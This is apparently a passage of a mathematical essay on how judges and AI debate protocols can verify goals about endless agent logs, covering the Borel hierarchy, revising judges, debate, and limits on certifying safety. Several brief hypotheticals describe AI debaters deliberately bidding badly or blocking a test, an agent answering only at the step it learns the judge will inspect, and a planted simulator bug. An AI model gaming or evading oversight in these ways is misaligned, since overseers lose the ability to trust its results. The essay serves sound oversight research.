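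For the other half, suppose that P is in Δ₂. Then P is a union of closed sets F₁, F₂, … and its complement is a union of closed sets G₁, G₂, …. The judge lists them as F₁, G₁, F₂, G₂, …. After each step, it finds the first set on the list that the log has not yet ruled out, and says yes if that set is an F and no if it is a G. Every play belongs to some set on the list, so consider the first one that contains it. The log eventually rules out each earlier set, since those sets are closed and do not contain the play, but it never rules out this one. From then on, the judge's verdict is correct and does not change. The Stanford Encyclopedia similarly describes how methods for unfalsifiable hypotheses replace each hypothesis with stronger versions that observation can refute.

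"It answers infinitely often" is not in Δ₂, because an adversary can make any revising judge fail. The adversary sends idle marks until the judge says no. The judge must eventually do so, or it would be wrong about the play in which the idle marks continue for ever. The adversary then sends answers until the judge says yes, which it must also eventually do, or it would be wrong about the play in which the answers continue for ever. The adversary repeats these two steps for ever. The resulting play contains infinitely many answers, so it meets the goal, but the verdict never settles. This strategy works even against a judge with unlimited intelligence and computing power.

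The same trap works for any goal with an ugly prefix, because after such a prefix there is always a continuation that meets the goal and one that violates it. The adversary follows a continuation that meets the goal until the judge says yes, switches to one that violates it until the judge says no, and repeats. Every prefix is ugly for "it leaks only finitely often" and for the 90% goal, so the adversary can defeat every revising judge on both. Any goal that a revising judge can handle must therefore be monitorable in Bauer and colleagues' sense, but some monitorable goals are beyond any revising judge. For example, "it answers infinitely often and never crashes" is monitorable when the log has a crash mark, but an adversary who never sends a crash defeats the judge in the same way.

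A judge can still settle on the correct verdict in one of the two cases, either when the goal holds or when it fails. For "it leaks only finitely often", the judge can say no at each leak and yes at every other step. The verdict then settles on yes exactly when the goal holds. When the goal fails, the judge says no infinitely often but may keep going back to yes. The list method gives a judge like this for every Σ₂ goal. For every Π₂ goal, swapping the verdicts gives a judge that settles on no exactly when the goal fails. For the 90% goal, the judge can report the shortfall, max(0, 0.9 − Aₙ/n), which tends to zero exactly when the agent meets the goal, though no single value shows whether it will.

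These failures also depend on which plays are possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia considers two rival hypotheses, that all but finitely many swans are white and that all but finitely many are black. Any finite set of observations is compatible with both, so an inquirer who keeps a hypothesis until the evidence contradicts it would never abandon a false one. But if one of the two must be true, an inquirer who switches whenever more than 70% of the swans so far have the other colour will eventually settle on the true one. Likewise, if the service agent is certain to end up either answering for ever or idling for ever, a judge can decide "it answers infinitely often" by going with the latest mark. This works because the promise excludes the plays that the adversary needs.

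### Counting changes of mind

A judge that changes its verdict at most once is more useful than one that may change it many times. Suppose the judge starts with no and makes at most k changes on any play. Let Uᵢ be the set of plays on which it makes at least i changes. Each Uᵢ is open, because the i-th change happens at some finite step, and each contains the next. The final verdict is yes when the number of changes is odd, so P contains the plays that belong to an odd number of the sets U₁, …, Uₖ. Conversely, given k nested open sets, a judge can count how many of them contain every continuation of the current log and say yes when the count is odd. Goals of this form make up level k of the *difference hierarchy*. A judge that starts with yes and makes at most k changes decides the complements of these goals.

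With one change allowed, a judge who starts with no can decide the guarantee properties, and one who starts with yes can decide the safety properties. "It answers at least once and never leaks" takes two changes, because the judge moves from no to yes at the first answer and back to no if there is a leak. The properties that can be decided with some fixed number of changes are the obligation properties. Putnam proved the computable version for his machines. A predicate can be decided with a fixed bound on changes exactly when it is a finite union of differences Aᵢ − Bᵢ, where a program can list each Aᵢ and each Bᵢ, and 2n changes are enough for a union of n differences.

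Some Δ₂ goals have no fixed bound on the number of times a judge must change its verdict. Suppose the agent's log opens with exactly k idle marks, and the goal is that the smaller of k and the total number of leaks be odd. A play that idles for ever fails. Once the opening is over, a judge knows k and needs at most k changes, so it succeeds on every play. But an adversary can force at least k changes by waiting for the judge to settle after each leak, and it can make k as large as it likes. Manna and Pnueli's claim that the obligation properties are exactly those that are both recurrence and persistence properties holds for goals that finite automata recognise, but this goal shows that it fails in general. The difference hierarchy continues through infinite ordinals to cover the rest of Δ₂.

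The documentation of Spot, a software library for temporal logic and automata, assigns 55 specification patterns that Dwyer and colleagues published in 1998 to their most precise classes. Of these, 37 are safety properties, 12 recurrence, 2 obligation, 2 reactivity, 1 guarantee and 1 persistence. None is clopen, so a judge who must stop on every play can decide none of them. A judge with a bounded number of revisions can decide 40, and no revising judge can decide the other 15. These counts don't show how often developers use each pattern, and the patterns weren't chosen with AI agents in mind, but the counts suggest that goals beyond Δ₂ are a regular part of specification work.

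### More goals than descriptions

Most properties are not Borel, and most Borel sets have no finite description in any given language. With four possible marks, there are as many plays as real numbers. Properties are sets of plays, and by Cantor's theorem there are more sets of plays than plays. An open set is determined by its good prefixes. Since all prefixes can be listed, choosing an open set amounts to choosing yes or no for each item on the list, so there are only as many open sets as real numbers. Each later Borel set is built from a list of earlier ones. A list of real numbers can be coded as a single real number, so there are still only as many Borel sets as real numbers, even over all the levels together. There are fewer finite descriptions than that, because all the texts in a fixed language can be listed in order of length, and no such list can cover the real numbers.

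Goals with no description first appear among the open goals. With finitely many marks, every clopen goal has a finite table of verdicts, so it can be written down. But each set S of whole numbers defines an open goal, "the agent answers, and its first answer comes at a step in S", and different sets define different goals. There are more such sets than there are texts, so some of these goals have no description.

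This is a weak objection to any particular specification, because people only give agents goals that someone can state. But it does rule out a universal specification language, even one meant only for guarantee properties or, taking complements, only for safety properties.

A goal with a short description may also sit high in the hierarchy. In infinite Hex, which Hamkins and Leonessi introduced in 2022, two players place stones on an infinite board of hexagons. Black wins if some path of black stones runs endlessly to the south-west in one direction and to the north-east in the other, with each end eventually staying inside every quadrant in its direction. This condition quantifies over infinite paths rather than numbers, so the quantifier rule does not apply. Hamkins and Leonessi left open whether the set of winning positions is Borel. Törmä found an equivalent condition that quantifies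 only over numbers and places the set in Δ₅. He also proved that the set is at least as complex as any Σ₄ set.

### When the judge is a program

Every play in an open set has a good prefix, but the judge may not be able to recognise it. For a judge who is a program, the relevant classes are the *effective*, or *lightface*, Borel classes. A goal is effectively open if a program can list clopen sets whose union is the goal. The judge can then run this program while reading the play, and approve as soon as the log is enough to show that the play belongs to a listed set. The higher effective classes use the same quantifiers as before, but a program must be able to carry out the test that follows the quantifiers. All five running goals meet this requirement, so their effective and ordinary levels agree.

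A small change to the first-answer goal yields an open goal that no program can confirm. The new goal is that the agent answers, and that its first answer comes at a step n for which the n-th program, in a numbering of all computer programs, never halts. This goal is open because the first answer determines whether the play meets it. For each n, there is a play in which the agent idles for n − 1 steps, answers, and then idles for ever. A program that could confirm the goal would confirm this play exactly when program n never halts. Running it alongside program n would then decide, for every n, whether program n halts, which Turing proved no program can do.

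If the goal says "halts" instead of "never halts", a program can confirm it by waiting for the first answer and then running program n. The good prefix may be complete at step 10, but confirming that it is good may take another trillion steps of computation. In the topological account, by contrast, the judge rules as soon as the good prefix is complete.

Safety goals have the same problem with bad prefixes. "Every arithmetical statement the agent makes is true" is a safety property, since one false statement violates it permanently. But no program can recognise every false statement of arithmetic. Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic defines the true statements, so this goal lies outside all the finite effective levels, although topologically it is as simple as "it never leaks".

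Revision helps with unfinished computation as well as with unseen steps. For the never-halts goal, the judge says no until the first answer comes at some step n. It then says yes, runs program n, and returns to no if that program halts. The judge changes its verdict at most twice. In general, a program that can revise its verdicts can decide exactly the goals in effective Δ₂. In Putnam's version for whole numbers, such a program can decide exactly what an ordinary program could decide if it could look up whether any given program halts.

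### What specification languages can express

Developers usually write goals for endless computations in *linear temporal logic* (LTL), which adds operators such as "next", "until", "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. Four of the five running goals are short formulas: "always no leak", "eventually an answer", "always eventually an answer" and "eventually always no leak". LTL cannot express the 90% goal, because LTL formulas translate into finite automata. *Recognizing safety and liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1987) uses *Büchi automata*, which accept a play if they can pass through an accepting state infinitely often, and notes that these are more expressive than most temporal logics.

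By Kamp's theorem, first-order logic with variables for steps and a symbol for "earlier than" expresses exactly the same goals as LTL. Automata can also count in cycles. An automaton can check the goal "there is an answer at every even step", with no restriction on the odd steps, by tracking only whether the next step is even and whether an even step has lacked an answer. LTL cannot express this goal. If a play has k answers, then one idle mark, then answers for ever, and k is larger than the number of "next" operators in a formula, adding one more answer at the front cannot change the formula's truth value. But it moves the idle mark from an odd step to an even one or back, which changes whether the play meets the goal.

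Automata cannot count without limit, so they cannot check some rules that a program can check with one counter. One such rule is that the agent must never have given more answers than it has received requests. Because an automaton with s states can't have a different state for every number of opening requests, it must be in the same state after i requests as after j, for some i < j. If j answers follow, it must treat the two plays alike, although only the play with j requests is allowed.

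| Language | Can express | Cannot express |
|---|---|---|
| LTL, or first-order logic with order | every request eventually gets an answer | there is an answer at every even step |
| Finite automata on infinite plays | there is an answer at every even step | there are never more answers than requests so far |
| Number quantifiers and a computable test | in the long run at least 90% of steps are answers | every arithmetical statement the agent makes is true |

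How hard a goal is to express doesn't determine how hard it is to judge. No finite automaton can express the rule about answers and requests, but the rule is a safety property, so a judge can catch any violation. The goal "always eventually an answer" can be written in LTL with only two operators, yet no revising judge can decide it.

The limits of automata also affect games against an opponent. Bouyer, Randour and Vandenhove (2023), in *Characterizing Omega-Regularity through Finite-Memory Determinacy of Games on Infinite Graphs*, consider games in which two players move along a graph forever, one trying to meet a goal and the other trying to prevent it. They prove that the ω-regular goals are exactly those for which a single finite memory, recording only information about the marks so far, lets both players play optimally on every graph. The 90% goal is not ω-regular, so for any such memory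 there is a game in which at least one player cannot play optimally with that memory alone.

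## What two debaters add to a finite judge

No judge alone can decide the property "it answers infinitely often", even if it can revise its verdict without limit. With the help of two debaters who know the whole play, a judge can decide it after two statements and one look at the log. The reasoning extends the best-known theorem about AI debate, in which the judge has limited time rather than a limit on how many steps it can read.

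### Debate as a string of quantifiers

Irving and colleagues model the human judge as a program H that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the question. H alone can answer only the questions in the complexity class P. If an agent may offer H evidence x, the answer to a question q is yes when ∃x H(q, x) = 1. This gives the class NP, which includes questions such as whether a van can visit 200 towns in under 3,000 kilometres. Finding such a route may be very hard, but H can easily add up the length of a route the agent supplies.

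A debate adds an opponent. Alice states x, trying to make H answer yes, and Bob replies with y, trying to make it answer no. Alice can force a yes exactly when ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1, because she needs a statement for which H answers yes whatever Bob replies. Each further statement adds a quantifier, ∃ for Alice and ∀ for Bob. A fixed number n of statements gives level n of the polynomial hierarchy. If the number of statements may grow polynomially with the length of q, debate can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. This follows from a textbook theorem that every PSPACE problem can be written as a formula with alternating quantifiers of this kind. Debate cannot go beyond PSPACE, because a program can work out who wins by exploring the tree of possible debates one line at a time, storing only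 the current line.

Irving and colleagues illustrate the theorem by counting primes. Suppose the question is how many primes there are below 2²⁰, or 1,048,576. Alice gives the correct total, 82,025, and says that 43,390 of them are in the lower half of the range, which leaves 38,635 for the upper half. If her total were false, the count for at least one half would be false too. Bob picks a half whose count he says is false, and Alice splits that half again. After 20 splits a single number is left, and the judge H tests whether it is prime. A truthful Alice wins whichever halves Bob picks. H does some subtraction and one primality test, instead of about a million tests. The same halving works for a long deterministic simulation, where the debate narrows to a disagreement about one step.

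Irving and colleagues call these results analogies and do not expect practical machine learning to solve every problem in PSPACE. The debaters in the theorem have unlimited computing power, and Alice has to know the number of primes before she can defend it.

### Debating an endless log

Now suppose the judge may run any program that is sure to halt, a statement may be any whole number, and both debaters know the entire play. The *defender* claims that the play meets the goal, and the *challenger* denies it.

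For "it answers infinitely often", the challenger names a number N, the defender names a number n ≥ N, and the judge inspects step n. The defender wins if step n is an answer. If the play contains infinitely many answers, the defender can always name one at or after step N. If the last answer comes at step 700, the challenger can name 701, and the defender has no winning reply. The other running goals work the same way.

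| Goal | Statements | The defender wins if |
|---|---|---|
| It never leaks | challenger: n | step n is not a leak |
| It answers at least once | defender: n | step n is an answer |
| It answers infinitely often | challenger: N; defender: n ≥ N | step n is an answer |
| It leaks only finitely often | defender: m; challenger: n ≥ m | step n is not a leak |
| In the long run at least 90% of steps are answers | challenger: ε > 0; defender: m; challenger: n ≥ m | Aₙ/n ≥ 0.9 − ε |

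In the last debate, the challenger might name ε = 0.01, the defender might reply with m = 5,000, and the challenger might then choose n = 7,000. The defender needs at least 6,230 answers in the first 7,000 steps. If the judge doesn't want to count them, the debaters can argue about the count by halving the range, as with the primes. After at most 13 halvings, the judge has one step to inspect.

The judge must be able to reach step n, whatever n turns out to be. A judge with random access can look it up immediately, but one who can only watch must wait for it, which could take years in a live deployment. The play must also not depend on what the debaters say, because an agent that learned which step the judge would inspect could answer at that step and then idle forever.

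What the debaters know matters even more. The challenger who names 701 knows that no answer will ever follow, and nobody can learn this from a finite part of the log. If each debater instead chose every statement after inspecting only finitely many steps, the debaters and the judge together would be equivalent to a single judge who inspects finitely many steps and rules. Such a judge can decide only clopen goals. The judge in a debate still makes only a finite check, but the debate works because the debaters use knowledge of the whole play to choose what the judge checks.

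### A fixed number of statements

The number of statements in a debate corresponds to a level of the Borel hierarchy. Suppose the defender speaks first and the two sides alternate, making k statements n₁, …, nₖ in total. The defender can force a win on a play x exactly when ∃n₁ ∀n₂ ∃n₃ … (k quantifiers) the judge's test favours the defender. For any given statements, the test uses finitely many steps of x, so by the quantifier rule the goal is in Σₖ. If the challenger speaks first, the goal is in Πₖ.

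Conversely, every Σₖ goal has a debate of this kind, because the debaters can retrace how unions and intersections build the goal from clopen sets. If the judge is a program, the same argument gives the effective classes. For questions about whole numbers, such as whether the q-th program halts, these classes form the *arithmetical hierarchy*, which ranks sets of whole numbers by the quantifiers in front of a computable test.

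Extra statements can let a debate settle more properties. The 90% goal is not in Σ₃, so no debate of two statements can settle it, and neither can a debate of three in which the defender speaks first. Several statements in a row by the same side are no more powerful than one, because a debater can encode several numbers as a single number.

All this depends on statements that can be arbitrarily long. If every statement has at most 1,000 characters, each quantifier ranges over a finite list, and finite unions and intersections of clopen sets are still clopen. A debate that caps both the number and the length of its statements, like the one proposed in 2018, therefore saves the judge work but decides only those goals about endless plays that a patient judge could decide alone.

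### Debates that always end

A judge could drop the fixed number of statements and require only that every debate end. *Open determinacy for class games* (2015) calls such games *clopen*, because the set of plays each side wins is both open and closed.

*Transfinite Recursion in Higher Reverse Mathematics* (2013) describes a classic example in which two players take turns naming ordinals below some fixed ordinal. Each player's own sequence must keep decreasing, and the first player who cannot continue loses. Take the ordinals of the form ω·a + b, where a and b are whole numbers, ordered first by a and then by b. From ω·2 + 3, a player can step down three times to ω·2. The next move must reduce a, for example to 1, but b can then be any whole number, even a billion. Every sequence eventually ends, but nobody can say at the start how long it will take. The second player can win by copying each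 of the first player's moves.

With debates of this kind, the judge can decide exactly the Borel goals. The debate for a Borel goal P starts from the defender's claim that the play belongs to P. If P is a union of simpler sets, the defender names one that contains the play. If P is an intersection, the challenger names one that they claim does not contain it. The debate continues with the named set until it reaches a clopen set, which the judge can check directly. This takes finitely many steps even if P's Borel level is infinite, because every path down through the construction of a Borel set is finite. If the play does belong to P, the defender can ensure that every named set contains it.

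Some goals need this freedom. For each k ≥ 1, let Pₖ be a goal in Σₖ but not in Πₖ. One such goal is that, for some k ≥ 1, the log opens with exactly k idle marks and the part after the first non-idle mark meets Pₖ. The defender names k, and the two sides then debate Pₖ in k statements. No fixed number j of statements is enough for the whole goal, because the same debate would then settle Pⱼ₊₁, which needs more than j statements.

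The proof that these debates reach only Borel goals is less direct. A strategy is a list of replies, one for each possible position, so an infinite sequence of whole numbers can encode it. Because every debate ends, the defender's strategy wins if it never leads to a finished debate that the challenger has won. This condition quantifies only over finite debates, so it is a Borel condition on the strategy and the play. The goal is the set of plays for which some strategy meets this condition. It is therefore *analytic*, meaning that it can be defined by "there is an infinite sequence such that" followed by a Borel condition.

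The plays on which the challenger has a winning strategy also form an analytic set, for the same reason. In a game that always ends, exactly one side has a winning strategy, so this set is the complement of the goal. Suslin proved that a set is Borel if it and its complement are analytic, so the goal is Borel. (Kechris's *Classical Descriptive Set Theory* and Moschovakis's *Descriptive Set Theory* are the standard textbooks.) When the judge is a program, Kleene's effective version of the theorem gives the *hyperarithmetical* sets, which continue the arithmetical hierarchy through the infinite ordinals that a program can describe.

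Set theorists also use more powerful debates. *Long Borel Games* (Aguilera, 2019) describes sets far beyond the Borel hierarchy through games in which two players settle whether a statement is true by challenging each other's claims. But a single move in these games can be a real number with infinitely many digits, which no finite judge could finish reading.

### Debates that only one side can end

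Suppose the service agent's log also records referrals from one support ticket to another, and a ticket can collect any number of referrals over time. The goal is that no customer can follow referrals forever. The challenger plays the customer, naming a ticket, then a ticket it refers to, and so on, citing the step at which the log records each referral. The defender wins as soon as the challenger names a referral that is not in the log, and the challenger wins only if the debate never ends.

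The goals that have debates like this one are the Π¹₁ sets, the complements of analytic sets. A strategy for the challenger wins if it never leads to a finished debate that the defender has won, so the plays on which the challenger can win form an analytic set, and the goal is the complement of that set. Conversely, by a standard theorem, every Π¹₁ goal has a debate in which the challenger tries to continue forever without breaking a rule that the judge can check. If the roles are reversed, so that the defender wins every endless debate, the goals are the analytic sets.

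The referral goal is in Π¹₁ but not Borel, so no debate that always ends can settle it. *Transfinite Recursion in Higher Reverse Mathematics* makes a similar change to the game of decreasing ordinals. It joins infinitely many copies of the game end to end, and the second player must win every copy.

A judge who must stop cannot use this extra reach. If the judge cuts every debate off after 10,000 statements and awards the unfinished ones to the challenger, the defender loses whenever a customer can be referred more than 10,000 times, even if every chain of referrals ends. If the judge awards unfinished debates to the defender instead, the defender can win even when a chain never ends.

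### Bidding for a threshold

A goal in Δ₂ requires very little argument. A judge who can keep revising its verdict eventually settles on the right one, so a judge who has to stop only needs to know a step by which this has happened. To find one, each debater names a step after which it claims the revising judge will keep to that debater's verdict, and the judge reads up to the later of the two. Suppose the goal is that the agent answers at least once and never leaks, and that in one play the first answer comes at step 12 and the first leak at step 4,000. The debater arguing that the play fails names 4,000. Whatever step the opponent names, the judge reads at least to step 4,000, sees the leak, and correctly rules that the play fails.

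The aeroplane example in *topological debate framework* works in the same way, with resolution in place of time. Suppose the simulator finds the wings safe at 1 metre, snapping at 10 centimetres, safe at 1 centimetre, and snapping at 1 millimetre and every finer resolution. Each agent bids a resolution, and the test runs at the finer of the two. If the agent arguing that the wings will snap bids 1 millimetre, it wins whether the opponent bids 1 centimetre or 0.01 millimetres, because the test runs at 1 millimetre or 0.01 millimetres and the wings snap at both. If it bids 10 centimetres, where the wings also snap, it loses to a bid of 1 centimetre. The agent with the right answer must therefore know a resolution beyond which the result no longer changes.

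The post extends this to resolutions that vary over the aeroplane. One resolution map *refines* another if it is at least as fine at every point. The maps form a *directed set*, meaning that any two have a common refinement, which here takes the finer value at each point. A map is stable if all its refinements give the same result as the map itself, and at least one stable map is assumed to exist. All stable maps then agree, because the common refinement of a stable "safe" map and a stable "snap" map would have to give both results. Each agent bids a map, and the engineer runs the common refinement of the bids.

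Varying the resolution can save a lot of computing. Suppose the model fills 100 cubic metres. One agent asks for 1-millimetre cells in a cubic metre around the wing spars, and the other asks for 2-millimetre cells in a different cubic metre around the wing roots. Both accept 50-millimetre cells everywhere else. The combined simulation has about 1.13 billion cells, compared with 100 billion if it used 1-millimetre cells throughout.

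If the engineer can't assume that a stable map exists, the agents have to bid one after the other. The first agent names a map and a result. The second names a refinement of that map, and wins if the simulator gives a different result for the refinement. This is an ∃∀ debate, like the one for "it leaks only finitely often". According to the post, threshold debate reaches its full power after a constant number of moves, whereas ordinary debate becomes more powerful with more rounds.

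Taking the finest bid also protects against disloyal agents. If 50 agents argue for each side and 49 of those on the correct side deliberately bid badly, one honest bid is still enough. But any agent can make the test impractical by demanding nanometre cells everywhere. The post proposes a small reward for coarse maps, which would discourage an agent that expects to lose anyway but would not stop one that has another reason to prevent the test.

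The comments on the post are mostly about unreliable simulators. One commenter imagines a simulator that fails only at rare resolutions, such as exact powers of 1,000. The post's author would divide the winning resolution by a random number between 1 and 10 before running the test, so that a debater can't aim for a faulty value. When the resolution varies, a debater could look for patterns of cells that mislead the simulator. The commenter expects that the other side could break up most patterns by adding noise to its own map, but not if each bid covers only a few places and the bids don't overlap. The author agrees that this case is harder. A user might detect the problem, but preventing it would require a better simulator.

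The author takes most seriously the case where the simulator never converges to the truth. One reply is that the honest debater would show the user an extreme example in which the software is obviously broken. Another is that the debaters would supply the simulators themselves. If one side submitted a 50,000-line program with a hidden bug, the other could answer with a 200,000-line program that fixes it and includes a formal proof that the fix works. The author concedes that this does not remove the difficulty, since someone must still decide which simulator is better.

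### Debaters who are programs

These results assume debaters of unlimited ability. Rabin proved in 1957 that for some games, a program can easily judge who won, but no program can carry out a winning strategy, even though one exists. Poonen (2012) gives a short proof in *Undecidable problems*.

The game uses a set S of whole numbers. A program can list the members of S, infinitely many numbers are outside S, and no program can list an infinite collection of numbers that are all outside S. Post showed in 1944 that such sets exist. Let g(n) be the n-th number the program lists. Alice names x₁, Bob names x₂, and then Alice names x₃. Alice wins if x₁ + x₂ = g(x₃), which a judge can check by running the program until it has listed x₃ numbers.

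Alice and Bob debate whether there are arbitrarily large numbers outside S. Bob defends this claim, which is true. Alice challenges him to find such a number above x₁, and he offers t = x₁ + x₂. She can refute him only by pointing to the place where t appears on the list of S's members. Bob wins by choosing a t outside S, and he can always do so, but no program can give him a winning reply to every x₁. If a program w could, another program could list the numbers x₁ + w(x₁) for x₁ = 1, 2, 3 and so on. It would then list infinitely many numbers outside S, which no program can do.

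Alice can use this to beat any particular program that plays Bob and always replies. She simulates Bob's reply to one opening after another while listing S, until one of Bob's sums appears on the list. She then plays that opening and wins. So for every such Bob, a program that has his code can win while arguing for the false claim.

This can happen in a game with three moves, but not with fewer. In a two-move game, if Bob has a winning reply to every opening, he can find one by trying replies in order and running the judge's test on each. If Alice has a winning opening, her program can store it. With three moves, Bob can no longer test a reply, because Alice has infinitely many possible answers to it. Poonen notes that Jones later found games with the same properties in which the judge only has to evaluate a polynomial.

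Rabin's theorem rules out a program that wins from every opening, but not one that wins from every opening below a fixed limit. If x₁ can be at most a million, Bob needs to store only one number outside S above a million. Actual AI debaters are likely to run short of time before uncomputability matters. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras point out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that the original theory relied on an honest debater who could simulate deterministic AI systems for an exponential number of steps.

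### Checking a transcript and predicting the winner

Checking a finished debate can be much easier than working out who would win it. In a one-move game that Poonen gives for a program p, Alice names a number x and wins if p halts within x steps. A judge can check whether she won by running p for x steps. But Alice has a winning move exactly when p halts, so no program can predict the winner for every p.

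The difference matters for how *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, by Aran Nayebi, classifies debate protocols. The paper places each protocol in the arithmetical hierarchy according to how hard it is to check a transcript. It puts the 2018 protocol and doubly-efficient debate in Δ₁, the decidable class, and prover–estimator debate, a 2025 protocol, in Σ₁.

The Δ₁ label fits the 2018 protocol as published. The number and length of its statements are limited, so a program could work out the winner by trying every possible debate. The Σ₁ label is less convincing because it rests on a provision in Nayebi's proof that the replay may include the question "does this program halt?", and the proof does not show that prover–estimator debate needs such a question. A replay of a bounded dialogue without that question would also be in Δ₁. The provision also helps only with programs that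 do halt, since running a program can never confirm that it will not halt.

Nayebi then shows that no program can decide, for every pairing of an agent with an environment, whether the agent has some chance of ever doing something catastrophic. Given any program p, one can build an agent that runs p and does something catastrophic if and only if p halts, so a program that could always tell whether an agent is dangerous would solve the halting problem. In Corollary 1, Nayebi extends this result to agents and checkers that can look up whether any string is a valid transcript of a given oversight protocol, and concludes that no such protocol can certify safety over an unbounded horizon.

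The undecidability result is sound, but the corollary puts the set of dangerous agents in the wrong class. If the valid transcripts form a Σₖ set, Nayebi puts the dangerous agents in Πₖ₊₁, but the formula in the proof describes the safe agents, those for which no catastrophe happens within t steps, for every t. The dangerous agents therefore belong in Σₖ₊₁. This fits the running example, where a judge can confirm that a leak has happened but not that one never will.

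The conclusion about oversight also needs a qualification. If an agent is deterministic and the judge can run its program, ideal debaters can settle whether it ever misbehaves with a single statement. The challenger names a step, and the judge simulates the agent up to it. The corollary does not rule this out, because looking up whether a transcript is valid differs from having an opponent who knows the best statement to make. If the debaters are programs, though, Nayebi's conclusion stands, because the debaters and the judge together form one program, and no program can solve the halting problem.

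In the one-statement debate, the judge must run the agent all the way to the named step, however distant it is. In 2020, Ji, Natarajan, Vidick, Wright and Yuen announced a proof of MIP* = RE, a theorem in quantum complexity theory which shows that a judge, called the verifier, can confirm that a program halts without running it to the end. The verifier sends random questions to two provers, who share entangled quantum particles but cannot communicate. Both try to convince the verifier that the program halts. If it does, they can succeed every time, and if it does not, no strategy succeeds more than half the time. The verifier's work grows only polynomially with the length of the program's text, however long the program would run. Unlike debaters, the provers cooperate, so the verifier relies on cross-examining them separately. RE is another name for Σ₁, so a verifier of this kind can confirm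 that an agent will eventually leak, but no general method of this kind can confirm that an agent never will.

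## Whether an infinite debate has a winner

In an infinite debate, one debater may have a strategy that guarantees a win even though no judge can ever tell who won. Knowing whether a debater has such a strategy does not settle whether a judge can identify the winner of a single play, or vice versa.

Suppose the debaters write the log themselves. The defender chooses the mark at every odd step and the challenger at every even step. Both see all the earlier marks, and the defender wins if the log contains infinitely many answers. The defender can win by writing an answer on every turn, whatever the challenger does. But no finite log is good or bad for this goal, so a judge who only watches can never announce the winner, even after a million answers in a row. The judge sees the defender's marks but not the rule behind them. (A judge who could read the rule could use it as a certificate.)

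Poonen's halting game is the reverse case: checking who won is easy, but no program can always predict the winner.

### Determined games

A *strategy* tells a player what to do at every prefix where it is their turn. It is *winning* if the player wins every play in which they follow it. A game is *determined* if one of the two players has a winning strategy. They can't both have one, because playing the two strategies against each other produces a single play, which only one player can win. It is less obvious that at least one player must have a winning strategy.

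Determinacy means that one side has a winning strategy, but that side may be wrong. If the rules let the defender win every debate, the game is determined but useless for deciding who is right. The rules must also give the winning strategy to the side that is right, as they do in the debates where the two sides choose numbers and the judge inspects one step.

Gale and Stewart proved in 1953 that every open game is determined. In an open game, one player, Alice, wins if the play reaches a good prefix, and the other, Bob, wins otherwise. Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Universal Learning*, call such games "finitely decidable" because if Alice wins, she knows it after finitely many rounds.

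For the proof, suppose Alice has no winning strategy from the current position. If it is her turn, none of her moves gives her one, since otherwise she could make that move and win. If it is Bob's turn, at least one of his moves leaves her without one, since otherwise she could win whatever he did. Bob can therefore keep the play in positions from which Alice has no winning strategy. None of these is a good prefix, because Alice has already won at a good prefix. The play never reaches one, so Bob wins. Closed games are determined too, because they are open games for the other player.

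### How long the losing side can hold out

In an open game, Alice may be guaranteed to win without knowing how long it will take. *Transfinite game values in infinite chess* (Evans and Hamkins, 2013) measures her distance from victory with ordinals. A position where she has already won has value 0. If it is her turn, the value is one more than the smallest value she can reach. If it is Bob's turn and all his moves lead to positions with values, the value is the smallest ordinal that is at least as large as all those values. Some positions never receive a value.

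Alice can force a win exactly from the positions that have an ordinal value. From such a position, she can lower the value with each of her moves, and Bob can't raise it. Since no sequence of ordinals decreases forever, she wins after finitely many moves. From a position without a value, Bob can keep the play among positions without values, so Alice never wins.

Evans and Hamkins apply this to chess on a board without edges, where endless play is a draw. In one of their positions, Black is to move and his best move is to send a rook up the board, as far as he likes. White then drives the black king towards the rook with a series of checks and mates it when it gets there. If the rook stops in row 10, White needs five moves. Black can make the game last longer than any number of moves he names, but not for ever. The position has value ω, the first infinite ordinal.

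At value ω, Black's first move fixes how long he can hold out. At ω·2, he chooses twice. For example, he might play on for 547 moves and then choose to play another 2,013. At ω², his first move determines how many such choices he will have. In a debate with this structure, a judge could set a fair time limit after the losing side's first statement if the value were ω, but not if it were ω·2.

Evans and Hamkins found positions with values up to ω³, and in 2017 they and Perlmutter published one with value ω⁴. In *Universality of Infinite Chess*, Bolan and Tsevas (2026) proved that every countable ordinal is the value of some position with infinitely many pieces. No position can have a larger value, because a player never has more than countably many moves. In their construction, two bishops chase each other through a tree of empty diagonals. A player picks a number by choosing how far to move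 along a diagonal, and loses on reaching a dead end. Positions like this can simulate every open game in which draws are possible.

Infinite values require infinitely many options. If Bob always has finitely many moves and each has a finite value, the largest of those values is also finite, so no position can be the first to get an infinite value. Capping the length of statements in a debate leaves finitely many options at each turn. Any side that can force a win in finite time can then do so within some fixed number of statements, though that number may be far too large to be practical.

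### Martin's theorem

Martin proved in 1975 that every game with a Borel goal is determined. The proof *unravels* the game, which means replacing it with a clopen game in which the players make extra commitments. *Borel Determinacy* (Buffard, Levrel and Mayo, 2024) gives a streamlined version of the proof.

Suppose first that the defender's goal is closed, as in "it never leaks". In the new game, the defender makes an ordinary move and also names a set X of positions at which the play has just become bad for this goal, claiming to be able to win from each of them. Winning from these positions is possible because the new games include finite plays with winners of their own. If the challenger accepts the claim, the play ends as soon as it becomes bad, and the defender wins if the final position is in X and loses otherwise. If the challenger disputes the claim, they pick a position in X and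 the play must pass through it. Every endless play therefore satisfies the goal if the challenger accepted and violates it if they did not, so this one reply determines who wins an endless play.

Most of the effort goes into showing that a winning strategy in the new game gives the same player a winning strategy in the old one. The proof then works up the Borel hierarchy. If a goal is a union of simpler sets B₁, B₂, …, one unravels B₁, then B₂ in the resulting game, and so on. Each step leaves a longer opening of the game unchanged, so the games approach a limit. In the limit game every Bₙ is clopen, so their union is open, and one more unravelling makes the union clopen. The Gale–Stewart theorem then gives one player a winning strategy, which that player can convert into one for the original game. Manthe (2025) reports a computer-checked proof of the whole theorem in *A formalization of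 Borel determinacy in Lean*.

The moves in these auxiliary games contain sets of positions, then sets of sets, and so on. Friedman had shown in 1971, before Martin found his proof, that any proof needs something like this. It must repeatedly use the axiom of replacement, which lets set theorists form larger infinite sets than the other axioms allow. The five running goals for the service agent need much weaker axioms. Montalbán and Shore showed in a 2012 paper that second-order arithmetic, a theory about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers, proves determinacy for all Π₃ goals but not for all Δ₄ goals.

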